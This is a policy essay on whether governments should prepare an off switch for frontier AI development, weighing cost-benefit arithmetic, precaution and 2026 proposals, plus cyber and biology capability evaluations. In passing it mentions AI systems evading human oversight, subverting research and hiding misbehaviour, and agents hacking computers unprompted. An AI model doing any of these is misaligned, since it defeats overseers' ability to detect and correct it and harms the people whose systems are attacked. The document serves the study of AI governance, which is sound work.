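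These models are about adopting a technology that already exists, whereas a halt to training would prevent new systems from being built. That makes a halt harder to defend on grounds of option value. Researchers can learn much from existing AI systems during a halt, but they may be able to learn some facts about a more capable system only by building one. A halt would then prevent them from learning some of what it was meant to give them time to learn. Having an off switch without using it yet avoids this problem, as long as the information comes early enough to act on.

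### A worked example

Suppose AI development over the coming years has a 2% chance, p, of leading to a disaster that costs $16 trillion, the pandemic-sized loss used earlier. Suppose also that a halt would prevent the disaster but cost $1 trillion. That is the output a halt would lose in a little over three years if new AI systems would have added half a percentage point to annual growth.

Halting today would cost $1 trillion and save $320 billion on average (2% of $16 trillion). It would be worth doing only if p were above 6.25%.

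The government could instead build the means to halt and wait. If the danger is real, there is a 50% chance, q, that a warning comes in time. The government then spends $1 trillion on a halt and avoids a loss of $16 trillion, so it comes out $15 trillion ahead. The average gain is

p × q × $15 trillion = 0.02 × 0.5 × $15 trillion = $150 billion

If there is no danger, the government may still halt by mistake, with probability f. The average loss from such mistakes is 0.98 × f × $1 trillion, or about $10 billion if f is 1%. At that rate, the capability is worth building for up to about $140 billion. If f is above about 15%, the government would be better off without the capability, even if it were free.

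| Chance of a timely warning (q) | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 15% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | −$19 billion | −$117 billion | −$264 billion |
| 50% | $140 billion | $101 billion | $3 billion | −$144 billion |
| 80% | $230 billion | $191 billion | $93 billion | −$54 billion |

If the ability to halt costs $10 billion to build and f is 1%, it pays for itself when p is above roughly 0.27%. Two people who put p at 0.5% and 5% would both reject a halt today, but both should want the ability to halt later.

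The $150 billion gain depends on the government being unable to improvise a halt after the warning. That is plausible for an international halt, since governments would have to find the chips, agree on limits and work out how to check compliance, but less so for a halt within one country. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today through the threat of legal action alone. If a government could already stop its own companies within weeks, preparing to do so would add little.

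Compute monitoring raises q, because officials who know where the chips are and what they are being used for are more likely to notice trouble early. Monitoring can also lower f by showing that a suspected danger doesn't exist.

### Two proposals from 2026

The best-known request for such a capability is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by 29 July, the day after its publication. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of progress outpacing people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure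 not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to ..." automated AI development.

This is an argument from option value. The letter gives no probability and does not mention extinction. Its signatories request tools, not an immediate pause, although nothing in the letter rules one out. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow down the race, while John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He noted that people could sign it without believing there was enough evidence to act yet or endorsing a particular view of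 the risks. He would have liked it to be more explicit about existential danger, but thought that leaving this out was one of the choices that made so many signatures possible.

The letter doesn't say what the tools are. The Institute for Progress tried to fill this gap on 6 August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper breaks the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to "pace" it is a good response.

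They found some support for the first claim. For instance, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, saw no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August, and Fist and colleagues allow that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. They consider the other two claims hard to measure and more dependent on qualitative argument.

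They still think that some preparation is worthwhile, and propose five conditions for choosing what to do now. A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
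5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

Economists and planners call a policy that meets the third condition low-regret. An actual halt falls far short of that condition if the risk turns out to be small. Compute monitoring does much better, because enforcing export controls also requires a government to know where chips are.

Five of the report's 23 recommendations concern verification. Fist and colleagues want prize competitions, a demonstration data centre, research programmes at two federal agencies, a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, and shared hardware on which researchers can try to break it. In one proposed competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. Besides verifying a halt, the technology might let companies prove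 to one another that they are keeping dangerous virology data out of their training runs.

A separate recommendation is that American intelligence agencies track where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for, without the other side's consent. The agencies would use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales. The Institute for Progress argues for this because inspecting declared data centres proves little if a rival has undeclared ones, and because governments may want a deal before the verification technology is ready.

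The 23 recommendations support monitoring and verification and would supply some of the technology and expertise needed to halt development, but none would give an official the legal power to order a halt. They also don't depend on the claim that it is time to act. The institute says it is "not arguing" that the automation of AI research currently justifies its own approach to pacing, which would move staff and chips away from the riskiest research. Fist, Khan and colleagues add in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for the economics blog Noahpinion, that they aren't certain pacing would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulated badly.

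Their reasoning is consistent with the worked example, in which the ability to halt is worth having even when the risk is too low to justify a halt. Some of the 23 recommendations may not be low-regret, however. Several would tighten American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would impose costs on American exporters and might make China less willing to cooperate.

### Agreeing on a trigger

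Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that AI systems will be running a company's research without human help within five years, while a colleague puts the chance at 60%. They are unlikely to agree on a halt today, but without settling their disagreement they might both accept an if-then commitment, a promise to halt if AI systems reach that point. If a halt would cost $1 trillion, the sceptic expects the promise to cost about $10 billion, or 1% of that. The colleague expects the government to need the halt and is glad to have it agreed in advance. The Institute for Progress similarly suggests that concrete thresholds could let opposing camps compromise, since some of their disagreement is about how far automation will go.

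A trigger works only if the two sides agree on what it would mean. Someone who thinks fully automated research would merely continue the current trend has no reason to halt when it arrives. If the two sides disagree, they may need to choose an event that both would find alarming, such as AI systems repeatedly evading human oversight.

The institute itself proposes only that CAISI, the government's AI centre, draw up guidelines that include risk thresholds and if-then commitments. It does not ask the government or companies to bind themselves to a particular set, and crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources. More people can accept that, but it gives the colleague in the example much less, because a government that has promised only to think about halting can be talked out of it when a threshold is crossed.

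A trigger must also be observable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how companies distribute their compute, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. It warns that no single measure tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and recommends reading several together. If companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, the combination would be more worrying than either trend alone.

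Companies hold most of this information. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, and they think compute use is among the measures best suited to it. Requiring companies to report how much compute they use for training, experiments and serving customers would therefore provide both monitoring and triggers for a halt.

### Would a government use the switch too readily?

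Officials who can halt AI development may be tempted to do so when there is no danger, to protect jobs, reassure voters after a frightening incident or help a favoured company. In the worked example, the capability has negative value once f passes 15%. That is a fairly generous limit for a single decision, but the capability may exist for decades. If the chance of a needless halt is 1% a year and the total danger stays at 2%, f reaches 15% after about sixteen years. This is a good reason to make the legal power expire unless the legislature renews it.

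Supporters can reply that governments can stop things without a purpose-built switch, and tend to do it crudely. New York has paused permits for very large data centres, fourteen states are considering moratoriums, and some senators want a federal one. The Institute for Progress says one reason to prepare is that public anger could lead to a badly designed response. If the alternative to a narrow halt is a general ban on data centres, a switch might reduce the damage from panic, even if it makes halts somewhat more frequent.

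This reply is more persuasive about verification tools than about the power to halt development. Better verification would let a government stop one kind of training while other work continued, but it would not prevent the same government from also banning data centres.

### Halts that never end

A temporary halt might also become permanent. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The moratorium became part of a broader programme to close every nuclear plant in the country. The moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests that began in 1958 became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending.

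The essay lists other moratoriums that did end: the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, the 2014 pause in research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. The wider campaign against nuclear power also contributed to the outcome in Germany, so the German case is weak evidence that a pause becomes permanent by itself. It does show that a temporary measure can help people who already wanted a permanent one.

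AI has people like that, and there are other reasons to expect a halt to drag on. If lifting it requires proof that a new system is safe, nobody may be able to provide that proof, because a capable system might conceal its intentions. Chips would also keep improving during the halt, so ending it could produce a sudden jump in capability that governments would be reluctant to allow. The essay estimates a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years. It also warns that training will become so cheap that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

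In the worked example, with q at 50% and f at 1%, the capability to halt loses all its value if a halt costs about $8 trillion instead of $1 trillion. On the same growth assumption, a halt of about ten years would cost that much. A government that expected its halts to last a decade or more would be better off without the capability, unless it faced a danger well above 2% or a loss well above $16 trillion.

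A halt agreed in advance can include an end date. The legislature could limit the halt to six months, require a new vote to extend it, and name the evidence that would end it sooner. This makes an indefinite halt less likely, though a later legislature can always pass another law. Anyone who wants MIRI's open-ended halt also can't use this protection.

### Warnings that come too late

An off switch is useless if the first clear sign of danger is the disaster itself. This is a serious worry with automated AI research, since the Institute for Progress expects that any acceleration could come quickly and with little warning. Current measurements may not provide much warning either. Chan and colleagues point out that most tests of research ability cover software engineering, and that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss AI errors. They also note that AI systems' attempts to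 hide misbehaviour could make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. In that case, a year without a disaster is less reassuring than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where each such year lowers the estimate of danger.

The ability to halt can still have value when q is fairly low. If f is 1%, it has some value as long as a timely warning comes in more than about one in thirty dangerous cases. Including the cost of building it raises that threshold, to about one in fifteen if the cost is $10 billion.

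A government can raise q by choosing an earlier trigger, but this causes more false alarms. In the example, each percentage point added to q is worth $3 billion and each point added to f costs almost $10 billion, so an earlier trigger is worth having if it adds more than about three points to q for every point it adds to f. The government can also raise q by shortening the time between the warning and the halt, which it can do by settling in advance who decides and by rehearsing the procedure. A government that needs two months to act, rather than a year, can still use a warning that arrives three months before a disaster.

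People who want a halt now sometimes argue that it is the only safe course because no trigger can be trusted. If they are right that warnings will not come, the switch has no value. But at a risk of 2%, a halt today costs more than it saves, so the lack of warnings alone doesn't justify one. Supporters of a halt also have to show that the risk is above 6.25%, or that the loss would be much larger than $16 trillion.

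### Preparation as a signal

Preparing to halt AI development may look like deciding to halt it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), CNN's report on the July letter, first said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and only then described the request for tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) was closer to the letter's text, describing tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". Mowshowitz complained that many opponents began by ignoring the difference.

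The confusion could be costly. Companies might rush to finish training runs before a limit arrives, and investors might stay away. Gans cites research showing that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% once a legal extension of product liability became possible. If the prospect of a halt reduced American output by even 0.05%, the loss would be about $16 billion a year, enough to use up the $140 billion in nine years.

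So far, the companies with the most to lose have not treated the letter as a threat. OpenAI responded that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world "will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic also welcomed the call for tools, though neither company had to give anything up to make these statements.

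The suspicion is also partly fair. On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Some of those who want the switch clearly expect to use it, and a government can't change that by calling its policy preparation. It can make the difference between preparing for a halt and deciding on one easier to believe by publishing the trigger and funding the low-regret measures first. It can also leave the legal power to halt for a separate vote, but that would delay the part of the capability that equipment can't replace.

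## Precaution where probabilities cannot be estimated

A break-even threshold is useful only to someone who can judge whether the probability of disaster is above or below it. Many people think nobody can make this judgement about advanced AI. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes of a decision but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* defends the idea against a standard view in economics that such uncertainty does not exist, and names AI as a problem that may involve it. The best-known advice for such cases is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that differ widely in which AI policies they would support.

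### What the versions require

The mildest version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Applied to AI, this would rule out a senator's demand for proof of danger before Congress sets up a register of AI chips, but not the objection that the register would cost more than it is worth.

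Stronger versions of the precautionary principle treat uncertainty as a reason to act. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes the strong principle as requiring serious measures to prevent any serious harm we cannot rule out. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, this would halt the training of a system by default until the company showed that the system was safe. The length of the halt would depend on the standard of proof. Regulators ask drug companies for good evidence from trials, which the companies eventually provide for many products. If regulators asked AI companies for certainty, the halt might never end.

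Any version also needs a way to exclude fanciful disasters. The philosophers Jeroen Hopster and Henry Shue both describe a requirement that a catastrophe be at least minimally plausible, which Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Smaller AI disasters meet this requirement fairly easily, since the median expert thinks at least one is more likely than not by 2050. Disasters the size of a pandemic are more speculative, but few critics call them impossible.

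### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

The most demanding version of precaution is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion halt is certain to prevent a $16 trillion disaster. The worst outcome is a $1 trillion loss with the halt and a $16 trillion loss without it, so the halt is the maximin choice even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion.

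This is obviously too cautious as a general rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore limits it to situations that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls:

1. People lack information about the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt it.
2. They care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.
3. They face outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner thinks climate change probably qualifies, because some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of abrupt change, and stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world output. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent 2% loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

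The condition that probabilities cannot be estimated is easiest to meet for the largest AI disasters. Individual estimates of "doom" differ enormously, whereas experts and superforecasters are fairly close on smaller disasters. A government that chooses a smaller worst case to avoid arguing about extinction therefore has less reason to ignore probabilities. For a disaster the size of COVID-19, the forecasts suggest a yearly chance between 0.03% and 4%, a range wide enough to cast doubt on any single figure but still informative.

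A smaller worst case is also easier to tolerate. Governments want to avoid another pandemic, but they have not been willing to do everything possible to prevent one. By contrast, almost everyone would find the death of a tenth of humanity unacceptable.

Monitoring and a halt differ most in the potential gains they give up. Monitoring that cost $1 billion a year would use about 0.003% of American output and let developers keep building better systems. A halt is harder to compare with Schelling's example, because his 2% loss stays constant, while the loss from a halt could grow. If new AI systems would have raised annual growth from 2% to 2.5%, a halt would leave output about 2% lower after four years, 5% lower after ten and 18% lower after forty. Judged by the gains given up, a halt of a few years resembles Gardiner's climate case, but a halt of several decades does not.

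Monitoring comes closer to meeting the conditions, but maximin gives it little support. A register of chips makes a disaster less likely, yet the worst outcome is still the disaster, plus the cost of the register. Taken literally, maximin therefore ranks monitoring slightly below doing nothing, unless monitoring is sure to prevent the disaster or limit the damage. An imperfect halt has the same problem, because somebody might train a dangerous system in secret.

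Supporters of maximin could reply that governments should consider only realistic outcomes, and that strict enforcement would make the disaster unrealistic. But deciding which outcomes are realistic requires a judgement about probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

### Would a halt give up much?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that a halt would sacrifice little. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he proposes indefinite limits on the computation used to train a neural network and on how fast the network runs. He would set them at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which took about 10^25 FLOP to train and needed 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to process text at human speed.

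His argument for stopping there does not depend on a probability estimate. Nobody knows how far AI can advance before people can no longer control it, and he thinks the threshold might be the next generation of systems or the one after. Stopping will also become harder as the systems become more powerful and developers compete more intensely. He would let people build superhuman systems later if they judged the systems safe enough, preferably with proof. He thinks that building a superhuman system is very unlikely to be reversible.

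If Aguirre is right about the benefits, a halt would meet Gardiner's condition about gains. He thinks people could get nearly everything they really want from AI below the limit. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought existing models could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if developers kept refining models of that size.

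These are reasons to think that a halt would do less harm than its critics fear, but they do not show that the harm would be small. Aguirre expects systems above the limit to outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It would be strange if they could transform society for the worse but add almost nothing of value. He replies that many of their supposed benefits are themselves dangerous technologies, which is true of some biology but much less true of better treatments for heart disease. Since he wrote, developers have trained models well beyond GPT-4's level, so a government would now have to set a higher limit or take away products that people already use.

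Aguirre's case is also not fully independent of extinction risk. He lists ten dangers, including mass unemployment, help for terrorists, extreme concentration of power, mass surveillance and the collapse of trust in elections, but says none is inevitably disastrous. He gives most attention to an eleventh, that competition will end with humanity losing control of AI. An argument that sets extinction aside must also set aside this kind of permanent disempowerment. Aguirre thinks good governance could manage the risks from systems below the limit. A reader who doubts that humanity will lose control could reasonably hope that governance could also manage the risks from somewhat more capable systems, and so support regulation instead of a halt.

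### Giving the worst case extra weight

A government can be cautious without considering only the worst outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to pay special attention to bad scenarios. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who cannot assign precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

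Given a range of 0.03% to 4% a year, an ambiguity-averse government could act as if the true figure were 4%. The halt that costs $150 billion a year would then be worth its cost, since it breaks even at 1.9%, but the $600 billion halt would not, since it needs 7.5%.

But a consistent pessimist should be equally pessimistic about how well the policies work. If the cheaper halt removes only 10% of the risk, it needs a yearly chance of 9.4% and fails too. Monitoring that removes only 1% of the risk needs a yearly chance of 0.6% and still passes. Pessimism about both the danger and the policies therefore supports monitoring but not either halt.

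Buchak's theory takes the other approach, risk avoidance. It gives the chance of a good outcome less weight than its probability and assigns the remaining weight to worse outcomes. In one version, the weight is the square of the probability. If AI development has a 98% chance of going well, that outcome gets a weight of about 96%, so the 2% chance of disaster counts as about 4%. With this weighting, the break-even probability for the $1 trillion halt falls from 6.25% to about 3.2%. If the weight were the tenth power of the probability, the break-even probability would be about 0.6%.

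People reasonably differ in how cautious they are, so somebody has to decide whose attitude to risk counts. Buchak argues that when we choose for others whose attitudes we do not know, we should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Frontier AI exposes nearly everyone to risks they did not choose, which is a good reason for governments to require more caution than a developer would choose for itself. But caution also imposes losses on people who did not choose them, such as patients who lose access to a future treatment, and those losses still count in Buchak's theory.

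Extra caution also matters much less if AI causes many moderate accidents instead of one enormous one. Buchak points out that repeating a gamble makes the total more predictable, which reduces the risk. Over a long series of small losses, cautious and less cautious people would choose nearly the same policy. Her method still needs probabilities, so it cannot help a government that has none.

### Sunstein's objection

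Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong precaution leads "in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A rule that forbids any activity until someone proves it safe would stop a company from training a new model, since the model might cause a disaster. It would also stop a government from halting the training, since the delay might deprive patients of a cure or let a less careful country take the lead. It would even forbid a register of chips, which could help a hostile state find targets.

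Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they often neglect the side effects of regulation. The victims of a halt would be especially easy to overlook, because most would never learn that a treatment might have existed. Sunstein also observes that European farmers use the idea of precaution to keep out American competitors who grow genetically modified crops. A company that already had the best AI model could likewise use the idea of precaution against its rivals.

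Some opponents of regulation make the opposite mistake. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen names the precautionary principle as an enemy and says that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He leaves out the people who might die because AI is developed too quickly. Sunstein himself cites case studies of asbestos and other hazards to which governments responded too slowly, and accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation.

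*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes two narrower rules. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. The rule for irreversible harm fits building the ability to halt AI development very well, since that ability is such an option. The rule for catastrophic harm might justify a halt, but it does not determine how much a government should give up for one.

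According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, eliminating the worst case is a poor idea when doing so imposes high risks and costs, removes large benefits or potential "miracles", or creates uncertain new risks. A long halt could do all three. Monitoring large data centres might create some new risks, but it would cost little and prevent no miracles.

### The reply from proportionality

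The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the precautionary principle paralyses governments only if they apply it carelessly. A usable version specifies the harm it covers, the amount of evidence it requires and the remedy it recommends. Steel also requires that the version used to justify a precaution not rule out that same precaution. If several precautions meet this requirement, governments should choose the least costly.

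Suppose governments had to stop any activity that could plausibly kill a million people. This rule may well forbid AI development, but it might also forbid a halt. If a worldwide halt delayed treatments that would have prevented 1% of all deaths, about 620,000 more people would die each year, and the total would pass a million in under two years. The 1% is only an assumption, but it is hardly less plausible than many AI disaster scenarios.

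If the rule covers only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, then on the same assumption a halt would take more than a thousand years to cause that many deaths. The halt passes the consistency test unless it could plausibly cause a catastrophe of that size in some other way, such as a war over enforcement. Leaving extinction out of the argument therefore makes a halt harder to defend against Sunstein's objection, and the difficulty grows as the harm in question gets smaller. Monitoring passes at either level because it does not delay treatments.

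Other critics doubt that any single rule can express precaution. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends mathematical results against precautionary decision rules to cases where probabilities are unavailable. *There is no core to precaution* argues that Gardiner's conditions fail to capture what people mean by precaution, and that a collection of practices from navigational systems does better. If these critics are right, nobody can derive a halt from the principle alone. Governments could still adopt particular precautions, such as inspecting large data centres, without claiming that they all follow from one rule.

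### The European Commission's criteria

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, base precaution on what societies wish to avoid instead of on a moral rule. The European Commission took a similarly practical view in its February 2000 guidelines on the principle. Under these guidelines, a government first decides how much protection it wants. Its measures should then be proportionate to that level, consistent with measures against similar risks, based on the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and open to review as evidence changes. The Commission allows total bans but warns that they are not always proportionate.

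Compute monitoring easily meets these criteria if it covers only large clusters. Governments already track nuclear material and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, so a register of AI data centres would be consistent with existing practice. Officials could adjust the reporting threshold as they learned more, partly from the reports. A threshold as low as the 16 chips in MIRI's draft treaty would be harder to call proportionate, unless the government also wanted to enforce a ban.

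Verifying a limit is proportionate only if the limit is worth having. International inspections of civilian nuclear plants are a precedent, though an AI data centre holds more commercial secrets than a typical reactor. Reviewing the rules would take longer than it would for domestic monitoring, because the parties would have to renegotiate them.

A power to halt AI development would resemble powers that governments already hold in other fields. Aviation authorities can ground a type of aircraft after a crash, and medicines regulators can withdraw a drug. One drawback of a power to halt AI development is that officials could use it needlessly. Having the power expire unless the legislature renews it would ensure regular review.

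An actual halt is the hardest measure to justify. It is proportionate only if monitoring and safety rules cannot provide the chosen level of protection, which is disputed. It is also hard to reconcile with how governments treat similar risks, since they mostly respond to the danger of laboratory accidents by regulating the laboratories. A six-month halt with stated conditions for ending it would at least be open to review. MIRI's halt could last decades, and someone would have to say in advance what evidence would end it. The Commission also wants precautionary measures to make clear who must produce the missing evidence, but a ban on building new systems could prevent anyone from producing it.

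### Restraints in biology

Scientists and governments have sometimes restricted research without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. The three cases below come from biology.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated harm | Engineered bacteria might spread drug resistance, toxins or cancer | An enhanced virus might escape or be misused | Mirror-image bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators |
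| Scope | Specified experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | New US funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Creation of mirror bacteria, but not of most mirror-image molecules |
| Who enforced it | Scientists, voluntarily | Federal funding agencies | Nobody; scientists appealed to colleagues and funders |
| How it ended | Safety rules replaced it | Case-by-case review replaced it | It has no end date |
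| What does not carry over to AI | A small field that depended largely on public money | Control through government grants | A technology that nobody yet used |

The recombinant-DNA moratorium began in July 1974, when a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, researchers agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. The pause succeeded partly because biologists used the time to develop strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which made many of the experiments safer. AI developers have no established equivalent, so a pause of similar length might end with the problem unsolved.

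The gain-of-function pause is a better precedent for government action, and it also illustrates Sunstein's objection. It initially stopped some MERS research that scientists considered important for developing treatments, and officials soon exempted several projects. The government replaced the pause with a review process in December 2017, but in May 2025 an executive order suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again. The government could enforce both the pause and the suspension simply by withholding grants. That would have little effect on AI companies that pay for their own chips, so proposals for an AI halt rely on controlling compute instead.

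Mirror life comes closest to meeting Gardiner's conditions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making bacteria from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. They gave no probability of disaster, but said nobody should create such organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Little would be lost, because research on mirror-image molecules for use in medicine could continue. However, the scientists feared lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. That worst case is so close to extinction that the example is of limited help to someone who wants to justify a halt on other grounds.

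A comparable restraint on AI would have to target work that is dangerous and of little use for anything else. Automated AI research is the usual candidate, but it fits poorly because companies expect it to speed up most of what they do.

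## Cyberattack, biological misuse and uncontrolled agents as security grounds

Governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens because they know what people could do with them, without appealing to a general rule about precaution. Some argue for controlling AI on the same grounds. Criminals or hostile states could use it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could break into other people's computers without being told to.

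The argument from these dangers to control of compute has five steps:

1. Frontier AI can do serious damage.
2. Hostile users will direct it to do so, or it will do so without instructions.
3. Defences will not be ready in time.
4. Governments can limit the danger by controlling compute.
5. Governments should therefore monitor compute and, if necessary, stop the work.

The security argument for monitoring compute and halting development does not involve extinction. Evidence that models can do damage became much stronger during 2026, at least for cyberattacks. There is much less evidence that defences will fail, or that controlling compute would contain the danger.

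### Cyberattacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In one test, a model starts with access to a simulated company network and attempts a 32-step takeover that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

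AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also estimates the length, in expert working time, of the longest hacking tasks that models complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the two newest models have since exceeded that trend. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and these models solved nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the models' limits.

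The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the tests did not penalize models for triggering alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but cannot say whether it could break into a well-defended one.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking ability. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did. A model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected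 browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, but it strengthened the safeguards and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, although a persistent attacker can try many times.

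These results are good evidence of ability, but neither AISI nor OpenAI estimated how much damage to expect. Taking over the networks of many small companies could cost their owners billions. A loss of $16 trillion, the figure used earlier for a very bad disaster, would require something like a long failure of electricity or payment systems, and the tests do not show how likely that is.

### Biological weapons

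Models also do very well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work, and written tests do not show whether AI helps a beginner with that.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

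Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it.

The trial offers only limited reassurance, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A very large effect from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain their own materials.

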